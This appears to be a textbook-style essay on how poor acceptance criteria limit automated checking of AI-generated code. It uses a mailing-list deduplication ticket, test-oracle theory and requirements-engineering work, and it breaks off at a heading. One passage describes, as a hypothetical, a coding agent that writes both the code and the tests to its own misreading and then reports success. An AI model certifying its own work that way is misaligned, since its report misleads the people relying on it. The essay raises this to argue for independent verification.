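# How the quality of acceptance criteria limits automated verification of AI-generated code

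## Requests, acceptance criteria, tests and verifiers

Automated verification uses one program to decide whether another is acceptable. The first program may run tests, check a mathematical proof or, more recently, pass the code to a language model for review. In each case it compares the code with a statement of what the code should do, which somebody has to supply. For AI-generated code, that statement is often a sentence or two in a prompt or work ticket. If it is vague, incomplete or wrong, a pass is weaker evidence that the code is acceptable.

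### From a request to a verdict

The intent behind a piece of software is what the person requesting it wants it to do, including anything they haven't written down. The specification is everything written about what the code must do, from a one-line ticket to a formal contract. An acceptance criterion is a condition in the specification that the finished work must meet to be accepted.

People or programs then turn the criteria into checks, and a developer or an AI system writes the code, either before or after the checks exist. Finally, a verifier applies the checks to the code and returns a verdict. A verifier is any automated procedure that accepts or rejects code, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or an AI reviewer (a language model instructed to judge the code against the ticket). The verdict concerns conformance, which is the agreement between the code and the specification, so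 it doesn't cover any part of the intent that the specification leaves out.

### The mailing-list ticket

Suppose the office manager of a small charity files this ticket: "Remove duplicate entries from the mailing list." Most programmers could do this in minutes, but the ticket has at least five open points, or questions about behaviour that a specification does not settle.

The least obvious one concerns the word "remove". *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates it with the list [1,2,3,2,4]. Keeping one copy of each number gives [1,2,3,4], while dropping every number that occurs more than once gives [1,3,4]. On the charity's list, dropping every repeated entry would unsubscribe everyone who had signed up twice, which is surely not what the office manager wants, but it would be correct for a prize draw that disqualifies double entries.

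| Open point | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated entries | Keep one copy | Drop every entry that occurs more than once |
| Letter case | Ann@example.org and ann@example.org are different addresses | They are the same address |
| Surviving copy | The earliest, with the name the reader first gave | The latest, with the name the reader gave most recently |
| Order of the result | The order of the old list | Alphabetical |
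| Blank addresses | Treat them as copies of one another | Leave every blank row in place |

A reading is an interpretation that answers all of these questions. Even with only two possible answers to each, there are 24 readings. There would be 32, but the question of which copy to keep doesn't arise if all the copies are removed.

Any implementation has to follow one of these interpretations. For the version with numbers, Lahiri gives a typical language model's answer, the single line of Python `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number in the original order. Run on a plain list of addresses, the same line would also treat Ann@example.org and ann@example.org as different, keep the earliest copy, and leave one blank address in the result. It would therefore settle all five open points without anyone having made a decision about them.

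Lahiri argues that a human developer would resolve the ambiguity through conversation and knowledge of the domain, whereas a model falls back on patterns in its training data. This contrast is slightly overstated, since hurried developers also guess and an agent can be set up to ask questions. Still, a person who works at the charity knows what the list is for, and the ticket alone doesn't give a model that information.

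### Acceptance criteria in prose and by example

The office manager could narrow things down with an acceptance criterion in ordinary prose:

> Every address on the old list appears exactly once on the new one. Capital and small letters make no difference.

Many teams prefer the Given/When/Then form, a template from a practice called behaviour-driven development. "Given" introduces the starting situation, "When" the action, and "Then" the result that should follow:

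> Given a mailing list with the entries Ann@example.org, bob@example.org and ann@example.org, in that order
>
> When the clean-up runs
>
> Then the list contains Ann@example.org and bob@example.org, in that order

The prose version is a general rule that applies to any list, but it doesn't specify which copy to keep. The Given/When/Then version shows which copy to keep, and a programmer can turn it into a test almost word for word, but it covers only one list. Code that sorts the list alphabetically would also pass that test, even if it doesn't preserve the original order, because Ann comes before Bob either way. Neither version covers blank addresses.

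### Tests and the oracle problem

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of interactions and o is an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether the observed output is right for x. In the mailing-list example, the Given and When lines supply x, and the Then line supplies o.

A script could generate a million mailing lists overnight as test inputs, but working out the right result for each is much harder. Software testers call this difficulty the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker considered programs whose output nobody can readily check. According to Howden's summary in a later paper, she suggested that the best course may be to write a second program, possibly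 simpler and slower, and compare their outputs.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activity (what the tester does to the system and then observes) to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle is undefined for some sequences. For a program that squares its input, the oracle can be the rule that output o is acceptable for input i when o = i². This rule covers every possible input, but hardly any business software comes with a rule so short and so clearly correct.

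The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from:

- Specified oracles (317 publications) rest on a formal specification. For the mailing list, one such rule would be that no two addresses in the result are equal.
- Derived oracles (245) rest on other material, such as an earlier version of the program or a relation that should hold between runs. Cleaning the list twice, for instance, should give the same result as cleaning it once. This is easy to check and useless for the first open point, since both [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] come through a second cleaning unchanged.
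- Implicit oracles (76) catch behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash.
- The remaining 56 publications deal with the case where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to look at the output.

That person is also the last resort when the other sources run out, because people know about expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

Barr and colleagues describe how an oracle can err by comparing a real oracle, D, with an imaginary one, G, that always gives the right answer. They concede that nobody can know G except in trivial cases. D may accept behaviour that G would reject, or the reverse. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, accordingly treats oracles as heuristics, which help a tester decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

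The vocabulary for these errors is easy to misread because two sources swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct (D ⇒ G), and complete if it accepts everything correct (G ⇒ D).

Lahiri distinguishes three ways of checking code against a specification by how much they cover. Testing tries finitely many inputs. Runtime checks evaluate conditions each time the program runs in production, so they cover real inputs, but they catch an error only after something triggers it. A proof covers all possible inputs but requires a much more detailed specification. Greater coverage does not remove the need for an oracle. A proof that the result contains no repeated address holds for every mailing list,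 but it holds under both the keep-one and drop-all readings, so it does not establish which is correct.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking whether the code meets the specification, and validation, which is checking whether the specification is the right one.

Easterbrook (2004), in the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, splits verification and validation into two questions each. The verification questions are whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements, given certain facts about the setting in which the program will run. The validation questions are whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements and whether they found all the relevant facts about the setting. Easterbrook singles out the first of the four as entirely objective and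 conceivably open to automation, provided that the specification is precise enough and the properties of the program and the computer are known. A script can confirm that no address occurs twice, but only someone who knows the charity can tell whether the newsletter needs one copy of each address.

Easterbrook's terms come from work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", explains how requirements, specifications and facts about the world fit together. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout, gives short versions of their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants. Domain knowledge describes the environment, the relevant part of the real world, as it would be without the new machine or in spite of it. A specification is something programmers can implement directly to help satisfy the requirement.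 This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which anything written about the code's behaviour counts as specification. Zave has since put the paper's message strongly, saying that the environment is the only thing where requirements are concerned.

The relation between these notions is that the specification, together with the assumptions about the environment, must imply the requirement. Sion and April write it in symbols and add the program:

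S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

Here R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. The sign ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, what is on its right is also true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent. Otherwise the relation would be useless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies anything.

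For the charity, let R be "no reader receives the newsletter twice" and S be "no two entries on the new list have the same address, ignoring letter case". S implies R only with an added assumption W, that each reader has only one address on the list. If a reader has signed up from home and again from work, a program that meets S will still send her two copies, and a test that checks only S will still pass.

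Van Lamsweerde works through a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the engine speeds up. Software has no direct access to engines or brakes. It can read a variable that reports the engine's state, and it can set another variable that controls the brake. So the specification is about variables: when `motor.Regime` is "up", `handBrakeCtrl` must be "off". Getting from there to the requirement takes two assumptions:

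1. `motor.Regime` is "up" exactly when the engine is really speeding up.
2. `handBrakeCtrl` is "off" exactly when the brake has really come off.

Put the physical events in place of the variables, and the specification turns into the requirement.

The requirement is meant to make the handbrake release when the driver wants to start. It also assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, which is false because switching on the air conditioning speeds it up too. On a hot day, the handbrake could therefore release when the driver doesn't want to move, even though the program correctly implements its specification.

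Van Lamsweerde mentions a more serious case, in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. He writes that the incident that followed might have come from the unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, a film of water may keep a moving aircraft's wheels from turning.

Sion and April use the same scheme to identify four gaps between what people want and what happens in production. The requirement gap is between R and S, and the conformance gap is between S and P. The evaluation gap is between S and the tests that the program's builder can see, which sample only part of S. The model gap is between W and the real conditions of use. They argue that verification against the specification can close only the conformance gap.

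### Agents that write the code, the tests and the report

Requirements engineers have known most of this for decades, but the division of labour has changed. Lahiri recalls that when OpenAI's Codex model appeared in 2021, AI coding tools suggested single lines or small blocks, and the developer reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. Now a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs on its own, may build an entire feature. Lahiri sees the developer turning from author into supervisor. In "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing what one wants and accepting the result with little or no review, the developer is closer to a consumer.

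The agent that writes the code usually checks it too. In the workflow that Sion and April describe as typical, one agent writes the program, creates the tests, decides the expected outputs, diagnoses test failures, repairs the code and reports that the job is finished. Suppose such an agent takes the charity's ticket to mean that any entry appearing more than once should be removed entirely. It writes code that turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4] and a test that expects [1,3,4]. The test passes, and the office manager receives a report of success with a list that is missing every subscriber who appeared more than once.

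Sion and April point to an older safeguard. Testing textbooks advise programmers against testing their own programs, and standards for critical software demand some independence between those who build and those who verify. Because agents produce code faster than people can review it, Sion and April would have people examine the evidence about the code instead of the code itself. Another response is an input contract, a rule about what a task description must contain before an agent may start work on it.

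## Why a check cannot certify more than its criteria say

When an agent writes both the program and the test, adding a second tester may not catch a misread ticket. A separate tester with the same one-line ticket could also take "remove duplicates" to mean dropping every repeated entry, and would then pass the same faulty program. To catch the mistake, the tester would have to know what the office manager wanted, and neither the ticket nor the code contains that information.

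### The argument in three premises

The general form of this problem rests on three premises:

1. An automated verdict depends only on the code, the specification and whatever context the verifier has access to.
2. The specification and the context fit at least two intents that demand different behaviour on some input.
3. The code satisfies one of these intents and not the other.

It follows that the verdict is the same for both intents, and wrong for one of them.

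Suppose a charity and the organiser of a prize draw both file the ticket "Remove duplicate entries from the mailing list", and both receive a program that keeps one copy of each address. The charity wants this, but the organiser wants to disqualify everyone who entered twice. If the verifier accepts the program, the organiser gets a false pass, and if it rejects the program, the charity gets a false alarm.

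Randomness does not help. An AI reviewer may give different verdicts on the same code on different runs. Suppose it accepts this program with probability a. It is then wrong with probability a for the organiser and 1 − a for the charity. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. The reviewer can avoid this only by giving no verdict and passing the question to a person.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a case from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use to test language models. The task in one exercise is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the tests required the largest integer. For a list such as [3, 7.5, "pear"], the model's answer would be 7.5 and the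 required answer would be 3. Richter and Papadakis point out that, without an oracle, a model that consistently follows the intended interpretation cannot be distinguished from one that consistently follows a wrong interpretation.

The second premise covers only intents that somebody might reasonably have. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses the same restriction when it defines an ambiguous specification as one with several plausible interpretations. The intents must also differ on an input that can occur. If the charity's sign-up form rejects blank addresses, it doesn't matter how the program would treat them.

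### Wanted, conforming and accepted programs

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) aimed to guarantee generated code for people who cannot program. They worked with Ansible, a language for configuring many remote computers from a central machine called the controller. They treat the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. This set usually contains more than one program. For example, a user who wants to copy a code repository with the tool Git won't mind if the program first installs Git on a machine that already has it.

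The programs that satisfy the written specification form a second set. If the specification is good, this set includes every program the user would accept, but it generally includes others too, because people leave part of their intent unwritten. A verifier can establish that a program belongs to the second set, but according to Councilman and colleagues, "only the user can solve" the question of whether it also belongs to the first. Lahiri likewise holds that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

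*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a third set, the acceptance set of a specification, which consists of all the implementations that a validator accepts. The validator is a deterministic procedure that combines tests, static analysis (examining code without running it), and checks on the interfaces between components and the software's overall structure. Because membership depends only on the validator's verdict, a program can belong to the acceptance set even if it isn't what anybody wanted.

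| Set | Which programs belong to it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Those the person would accept | The person changes their mind |
| Conforming | Those that satisfy the specification | Someone edits the specification |
| Accepted | Those the verifier passes | Someone changes the checks |

Lahiri's "remove duplicates" example shows how these sets differ. He adds two conditions meant to require removing every copy of a repeated number. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original list must be in the result. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], these conditions accept [1,3,4] and reject [1,2,3,4], as he intends. They also accept [4,3,1], which may or may not be acceptable, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a new duplicate, because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result.

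Better tests bring the set of accepted programs closer to the set that conforms to the specification. Sion and April measure their evaluation gap as the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing a hidden suite based on the same specification. The gap can reveal code that works only on the inputs its builder could see. But if both suites rest on the same misreading of the ticket, the gap can be zero even when every program is wrong.

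Finite coverage is therefore a separate problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) notes that a passing test suite does not show what happens on untested inputs, and more tests reduce that uncertainty. Even if the charity could run its program on every possible mailing list and check that no address appears twice, a program that keeps one copy of each repeated address and a program that deletes every subscriber who appears more than once would both pass. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that verification pipelines offer little help in judging the specification itself.

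Alenezi argues that strengthening any part of the validator shrinks the acceptance set and so tightens the guarantee. This is true for guarantees of conformance, but a smaller acceptance set isn't always closer to the intent. For example, a new test requiring alphabetical order would shrink the set, but if the charity wanted to keep the old order, the test would reject exactly the programs the charity wanted.

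### A pass in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a specification leaves five points open, and a coding model guesses each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it guesses all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Suppose also that 80% of the model's programs conform to everything the specification settles. The tests pass all of these, along with 20% of the programs that don't conform. Out of 1,000 programs, 800 conform and pass, and 40 of the other 200 also pass. A program that passes therefore conforms with probability 800/840, or about 0.95. It meets the intent only if the model also made five right guesses, so the probability that it does is 0.95 × 0.59, or about 0.56.

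| Open points that remain | Probability of meeting the intent after a pass, with these tests | The same, with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Perfect tests raise the probability only from 0.56 to 0.59. Getting one question answered raises it to 0.62 with the existing tests and to 0.66 with perfect ones. Most software also can't be tested perfectly, whereas the office manager could probably answer a question about duplicates in under a minute.

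This calculation depends on several assumptions, the first being that the five guesses are independent. For the mailing list they clearly aren't, because the question of which copy to keep doesn't arise if all copies are removed. Without independence, the probability that all five guesses are right could be as low as 0.5, if no two guesses are ever wrong together, or as high as 0.9, if all five are always right or wrong together. In the latter case, the answer to one question would also show whether the other four guesses were right.

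The calculation also assumes that guessing right is unrelated to passing the tests, and the ceiling of 0.59 holds only if that is true. In practice, a model that understands the task may both guess right and implement well, so a pass would be indirect evidence about the guesses. In the extreme case where every program with five right guesses also conforms, the probability after a pass is about 0.70, and perfect tests would raise it to 0.74. If wrong guesses instead occur in conforming programs as often as these numbers allow, the probability after a pass drops to about 0.46.

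The tests here check only what the specification settles. A tester could write a test for duplicates that catches wrong guesses if they happened to share the office manager's view, but otherwise the test would reject right ones. Generating the program several times and comparing the results doesn't reliably show which has happened, because models often repeat the same misreading.

### Information outside the ticket

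One objection is that a verifier rarely starts from the ticket alone. It can also use implicit oracles, such as the rule against crashing, which require no knowledge of the feature being built. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology also list looping forever and leaking user data among the things a program should not do on any input.

Such rules are useful, but they do little to settle which reading of a particular ticket is right, since code that keeps one copy and code that drops all copies both run without crashing. The rules also have exceptions that depend on intent. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications and a language model writes the code. By default, the model must prove that its program eventually stops, but the language has a marker for procedures that are supposed to run forever, such as a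 loop that waits for events and responds to them.

The surrounding code is often more informative. Suppose the charity's repository contains an older script that converts every address to lower case before comparing it with others. A verifier that finds this script has good evidence that comparisons should ignore letter case. This evidence is weaker when the ticket asks for a change in behaviour, because someone still has to decide which parts of the old behaviour should stay.

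The effective specification is everything available to the verifier that bears on what the code should do. It includes the ticket, general rules, existing behaviour, the repository's conventions and, for an AI reviewer, whatever the model learned in training. Extra information enlarges the effective specification, but the three premises still apply. If the enlarged specification still fits two intents that call for different behaviour, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

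Examples in a task description can supply much of what the prose leaves out. When Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 versions of the MBPP exercises that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, it solved 44.0% on the first attempt, down from 79.7% with the original descriptions. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, an underspecified version lowered the share only from 92.9% to 87.9%. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller drop to the sample inputs and outputs in the HumanEval descriptions, which partly make up for the missing prose. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different exercises and their descriptions were changed in different ways.

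Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on why natural language should not fully replace formal languages, express the limit in terms of information theory. They describe a chain of four steps:

Y → T → U → Ŷ

Y is the output the person has in mind, T is the task (the set of outputs they would accept), U is the written description and Ŷ is what the model generates. If each step depends only on the one before it, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

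I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U)

where I(Y; U), the mutual information, measures in bits how much the description reduces uncertainty about the output in the person's mind. The generated program cannot carry more information about that output than the description does. The charity and the prize-draw organiser send the same words, so the description contains no information about which of them is asking, and neither does a program or a verdict that depends on the description alone. If the model can also look at each customer's repository, then the repository has to count as part of U for the inequality to hold.

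A model's general knowledge is the same whoever files the ticket, so it can help the model guess what most people mean by "remove duplicates" but cannot distinguish the charity from the organiser. One could add the usual reading to the effective specification as a rule to keep one copy unless told otherwise. A verifier could then certify that the code follows this rule, but the organiser would still get the wrong list.

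Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to write Ansible code for the instruction "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". This could mean copying the file within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. The researchers meant the first, but all six models produced only code that copied from the controller to the remote computer, possibly because this is the default in Ansible's copy module. A reviewer that assumed the same default would presumably have approved the code.

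The usual reading of a specification can also change without anyone editing it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, then measured how often language models met requirements that the prompt had omitted. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did much better on formatting (70.7% of cases) than on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. These conditional requirements resemble the edge cases that cause trouble in software.

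Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same models. When a model was updated, performance on 5.9% of the omitted requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for requirements that the prompt stated. None of the three tasks involved writing code, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest model filled in more of the omitted requirements than the weakest, so current models probably fill in more still. But a team that relies on a model's defaults as part of its specification has to check them again after every update.

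The argument is partly trivial because of how the effective specification is defined. If every piece of helpful information counts as specification, a check cannot go beyond it. The first premise is close to a definition, and the conclusion follows easily from the two premises. The substantive claim is the second premise, that real tasks still leave important questions open after everything available has been counted. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a ticket for a new product and a small change to a well-documented system.

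### A specification with no open points

The second premise would fail if a specification left nothing open. Djinnlang comes close to this. Besides showing that the code meets the specification, the model must prove that no other result would meet it. In symbols, for every valid input x and any outputs o₁ and o₂, with q(x, o) meaning that output o satisfies the specification for x:

q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

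A second proof has to show that at least one output satisfies the specification, which rules out contradictory requirements.

Henniger and colleagues specify the maximum of a non-empty list of integers in two lines: the result is in the list, and no element of the list is greater than the result. Exactly one number satisfies both lines, so Djinnlang accepts the specification. It would reject the charity's corresponding rule, that every address on the old list appears exactly once on the new one, because the same addresses in a different order also satisfy it. The programmer would have to choose an order before Djinnlang produced any code.

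An unambiguous specification prevents the model from quietly choosing between different outputs, but the programmer can still specify the wrong one. In one of the Djinnlang examples, a function turns text into an integer and returns 0 if the text isn't a number. The specification is unambiguous, but "0" and "hello" both produce 0. That may be fine for one programmer and a serious mistake for another who copied the line without thinking. Every proof succeeds for both because they submitted the same specification.

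Henniger and colleagues say that the verifier enforces the programmer's will "as we wrote it down in the specification", and they don't claim that the method eliminates all bugs. The method also doesn't constrain performance, so the model can write code that is very slow on certain inputs, which an attacker could use to overload a service. The same Djinnlang program can therefore match the intent of a programmer who needs a fast response and of one who doesn't. They suggest letting programmers set limits on running time in future versions.

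### Open points left on purpose

Acceptance criteria should leave some points open. If the charity doesn't care about the order of its mailing list, the old order and alphabetical order are both right, so the model cannot guess wrong. In the invented example, such a point contributes a factor of 1 instead of 0.9. If two of the five points are like this, the ceiling rises from 0.59 to 0.73 without any addition to the criteria.

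Wagner and colleagues use the term "indifferent underspecification" for requests that deliberately allow variation, such as "use any reasonable color scheme." In pragmatic underspecification, the person does have a preference and expects the listener to infer it from the context, so a wrong inference is a failure of communication.

They also measure how much a task demands. For equally likely outputs, the specificity of a task is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones. If all 24 readings of the mailing-list ticket are equally likely and the charity would accept only one, the model needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information to find it. If any order will do, two readings are acceptable and the model needs only log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. The difference is exactly one bit, which is the amount of information an answer about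 the order would have supplied.

Wagner and colleagues describe two cases between a firm preference and complete indifference that fit the argument less neatly. In the first, delegation, a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" trusts the engineer's judgment on the details, although some choices would still be unacceptable. A verifier would have to decide whether a choice was reasonable, a much looser criterion than a fixed answer. The second is a latent preference, which people discover only when they see the result. The office manager may have no view on alphabetical order until she opens the new list and can't find the most recent subscribers at the end. When the verifier ran, she had no intent on this point for the program to meet or miss, and asking her beforehand might not have brought one out.

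In a ticket, a detail left open on purpose looks the same as one left out by mistake. A short note such as "any order will do" makes clear that the choice is deliberate and that tests should not require a particular order. Djinnlang has a construct for the same purpose, the relation, which may allow several outputs for one input. One example is a relation for the rules of Sudoku, since a puzzle with few given digits can have many valid solutions.

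### Being right without being certified

AI-generated code may still usually be right. Suppose that 95 out of 100 customers who ask to remove duplicates want to keep one copy, and that a model always writes a program that does this, so it is right for 95 of them. A verifier that checks only for repeated addresses passes all 100 programs, including the five that delete the wrong entries. Someone who knew the 95% figure should therefore be 95% confident that a program handles duplicates as the customer wanted, both before and after it passes.

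A high success rate may be enough for a team that produces many small tools and can tolerate some mistakes. But certification is a claim about a particular program for a particular person, and an average success rate is a poor basis for that claim when one of the five unusual customers has a lot to lose.

A better model can raise the success rate without any change to the tests. In the invented example, if the model guessed each open point right with probability 0.98 instead of 0.9, the ceiling would rise from 0.59 to about 0.90. The tests would not show this, because they don't cover the open points. To learn how well the model guesses, someone would have to sample past tickets, ask the people who filed them what they had wanted, and compare their answers with the code.

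## How acceptance criteria fail

Seven defects in acceptance criteria are worth telling apart, since they lead to different wrong verdicts and need different repairs.

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes code that the requester would not accept, and a false rejection occurs when it fails code that the requester would accept. An arbitrary verdict depends on a choice, such as a time limit, that the builder of the check made without any basis in the specification.

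| Defect | What is wrong | Mailing-list example | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A term has no threshold | "The clean-up is fast." | Arbitrary |
| Ambiguity | The wording has several definite readings | "Remove duplicate entries." | Arbitrary, or false acceptance if coder and tester share a wrong reading |
| Incompleteness | The criteria omit a case that matters | Nothing about blank addresses | False acceptance |
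| Contradiction | No program can meet all the criteria | "Each address appears once" and "Each subscriber keeps a separate entry", when a couple shares an address | False rejection, if the checks include such a case |
| Unobservability | The verifier has no access to what the criterion is about | "No reader receives two copies", when a reader may have two addresses | False acceptance |
| Excess detail | A design choice appears as a requirement | "Find the duplicates by sorting the list." | False rejection |
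| Error | The criterion is clear and testable, but not what the person wanted | "Keep the entry in the last row", when the newest entries are at the top | False acceptance of programs that follow it, false rejection of the ones wanted |

### From the defect to the wrong verdict

Suppose the clean-up takes 40 seconds. A tester who takes "fast" to mean within ten seconds would reject the program, while one who takes it to mean within a minute would accept it. The office manager, who runs it once a month, might have been happy with five minutes. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from a professional body for systems engineers, lists vague words to avoid, such as "adequate", "reasonable" and "approximately". It also warns against escape clauses such as "where possible", which tend to cause false acceptance. If the criterion is "remove blank rows where possible", a program that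 removes none can pass unless someone shows that removal was possible.

Unlike a vague criterion, an ambiguous one has two or more definite readings. If the coder and the tester both adopt the drop-all reading of the charity's ticket, incorrect code passes, which is a false acceptance. If only the tester adopts it, correct code fails, which is a false rejection. If only the coder adopts it, the test correctly rejects the code. When they disagree, the test at least fails, and someone may investigate.

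When acceptance criteria omit a case, there is usually no check for it, so any behaviour passes. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI coding, warns that if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, the unit test will pass even though the code is broken. To catch such cases, it proposes testing general properties on thousands of random inputs. Its example for a sorting function checks that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. However, a function that always returned an empty list would also pass, because the test doesn't require the result to contain the original numbers.

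Two criteria may contradict each other on only a few inputs. A program can meet both criteria in the table if no two people on the list share an address, so a test suite without a shared address won't reveal the conflict. Djinnlang requires a proof that an acceptable output exists for every valid input, which would expose the conflict, but ordinary test suites have no such step. An AI reviewer might also overlook one of the two criteria, which would make its verdict arbitrary.

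The criterion "No reader receives two copies" is clear and sets an exact limit, but it can't be checked directly because the file contains addresses, not people. The tester has to check for repeated addresses instead, which misses a reader who has two. "Fast" has the opposite problem, since anyone can measure the seconds but nobody has set a limit.

A program that finds duplicates without sorting may give the charity exactly the list it wants, but a verifier that enforces the sorting rule will reject it. That rejection follows the specification but is wrong given what the charity intended. If the sorting rule replaces a criterion about the result, false acceptance is also possible, because a program can sort the list and then delete the wrong entries. Some design choices are real requirements, however. INCOSE's rule against prescribing the implementation allows exceptions when there is a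 reason to constrain the design, for example if the charity's web host runs only one programming language.

In the example of an error, the office manager wants to keep each reader's most recent entry and assumes that new sign-ups go to the bottom of the file, but they go to the top. Her criterion is precise and easy to test, but it makes the verifier accept programs that keep the oldest entry and reject those that keep the newest. Better wording won't help, because she is mistaken about the order of the entries in the file.

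### The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 characteristics

The international standard for requirements engineering is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). A third edition is a draft international standard. *UOOR* (Naumcheva, Ebersold and colleagues, 2025) lists the current edition's characteristics of a good requirement: necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, conforming and traceable. "Singular" means that a requirement states only one thing, and "traceable" means that people can follow it back to its source and forward into the product.

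Most of the seven defects violate one of these characteristics. Vague and ambiguous criteria violate "unambiguous", unobservable ones violate "verifiable", and erroneous ones violate "correct". Excess detail violates "appropriate", which INCOSE defines to include the amount of detail. Contradiction is different because each of the two criteria may be flawless by itself, so the standard has a separate list of characteristics for sets of requirements.

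The standard also applies the distinction between verification and validation to the requirements themselves. Requirements verification confirms by examination that they are well-formed, and requirements validation confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intend. A careful reader who has never met the office manager could do much of the verification, but could not tell that she is wrong about the order of the file.

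Even a well-formed requirement can leave details unspecified. *ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on finding requirements in documents automatically, illustrates the standard's sentence pattern with an invoice system that "shall display pending customer invoices in ascending order of invoice due date". The sentence names a subject, an action and a verifiable constraint, but it doesn't specify the order of invoices due on the same day. If the accounts department doesn't care about that order, the omission is harmless.

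### Conventions that nobody writes down

Suppose everyone who runs newsletters knows that an opt-out overrides a sign-up, so nobody writes it in the ticket. If Ann is on the list twice, once as a subscriber and once marked "unsubscribed", the "unsubscribed" entry is the one to keep.

Whether a ticket is incomplete depends on who will read it. INCOSE's definition of "unambiguous" requires that a requirement have only one interpretation for "all intended audiences". *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at a software company. Two of the researchers could not tell what "their" referred to in one feature description, but both practitioners who knew the system could. The practitioners also saw little risk in the word "should", which their developers understood as an instruction.

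A coding agent may well know a convention that a whole trade shares, because people have probably written about it somewhere, but it is less likely to know one that exists only in a single office. The verdict, though, depends more on the checks than on what the agent knows. If no test for newsletter code includes an unsubscribed duplicate, a pass is no direct evidence that the code respects opt-outs. It is therefore reasonable to class an unwritten convention as incompleteness whenever the coder or whoever writes the checks might not share it, and adding one sentence to the criteria usually fixes the problem.

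### Qualities without a pass/fail line

Femmer and colleagues cite a requirement that the architecture and programming ensure "a simple and efficient maintainability", which they class as subjective language. Maintainability is how easily programmers can change the code later. At first, the problem appears to be ordinary vagueness that a threshold would fix.

It is hard to find something to apply the threshold to, because a team learns how easy the code is to change only when someone changes it, perhaps a year after acceptance. At acceptance, a tool can measure only substitutes, such as the length of functions. Replacing the vague criterion with a limit of 40 lines per function makes it clear and testable but may introduce an error, since the limit rejects a readable function of 50 lines and accepts a confusing set of very short ones.

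Whether such a quality is verifiable depends on the definition of "verifiable". *Checklist*, a list of review questions for general requirements, includes one on whether a clear pass/fail criterion is possible. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) is more permissive and allows a test, an inspection or an analysis, as long as the check is finite and cost-effective. INCOSE's definition requires wording that allows verification "to the approving authority's satisfaction". Under the two looser definitions, the charity could write, "Our developer has read the code and is willing to maintain it." A person can apply this criterion, but an automated verifier can check only that the developer has signed the statement.

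Maintainability is therefore best classed as unobservable for an automated verifier. A team could get some direct evidence by timing a second programmer making a typical change, such as adding a postcode to each entry. This tests only one of the many changes that might come later, so a good result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Outputs with a correct range

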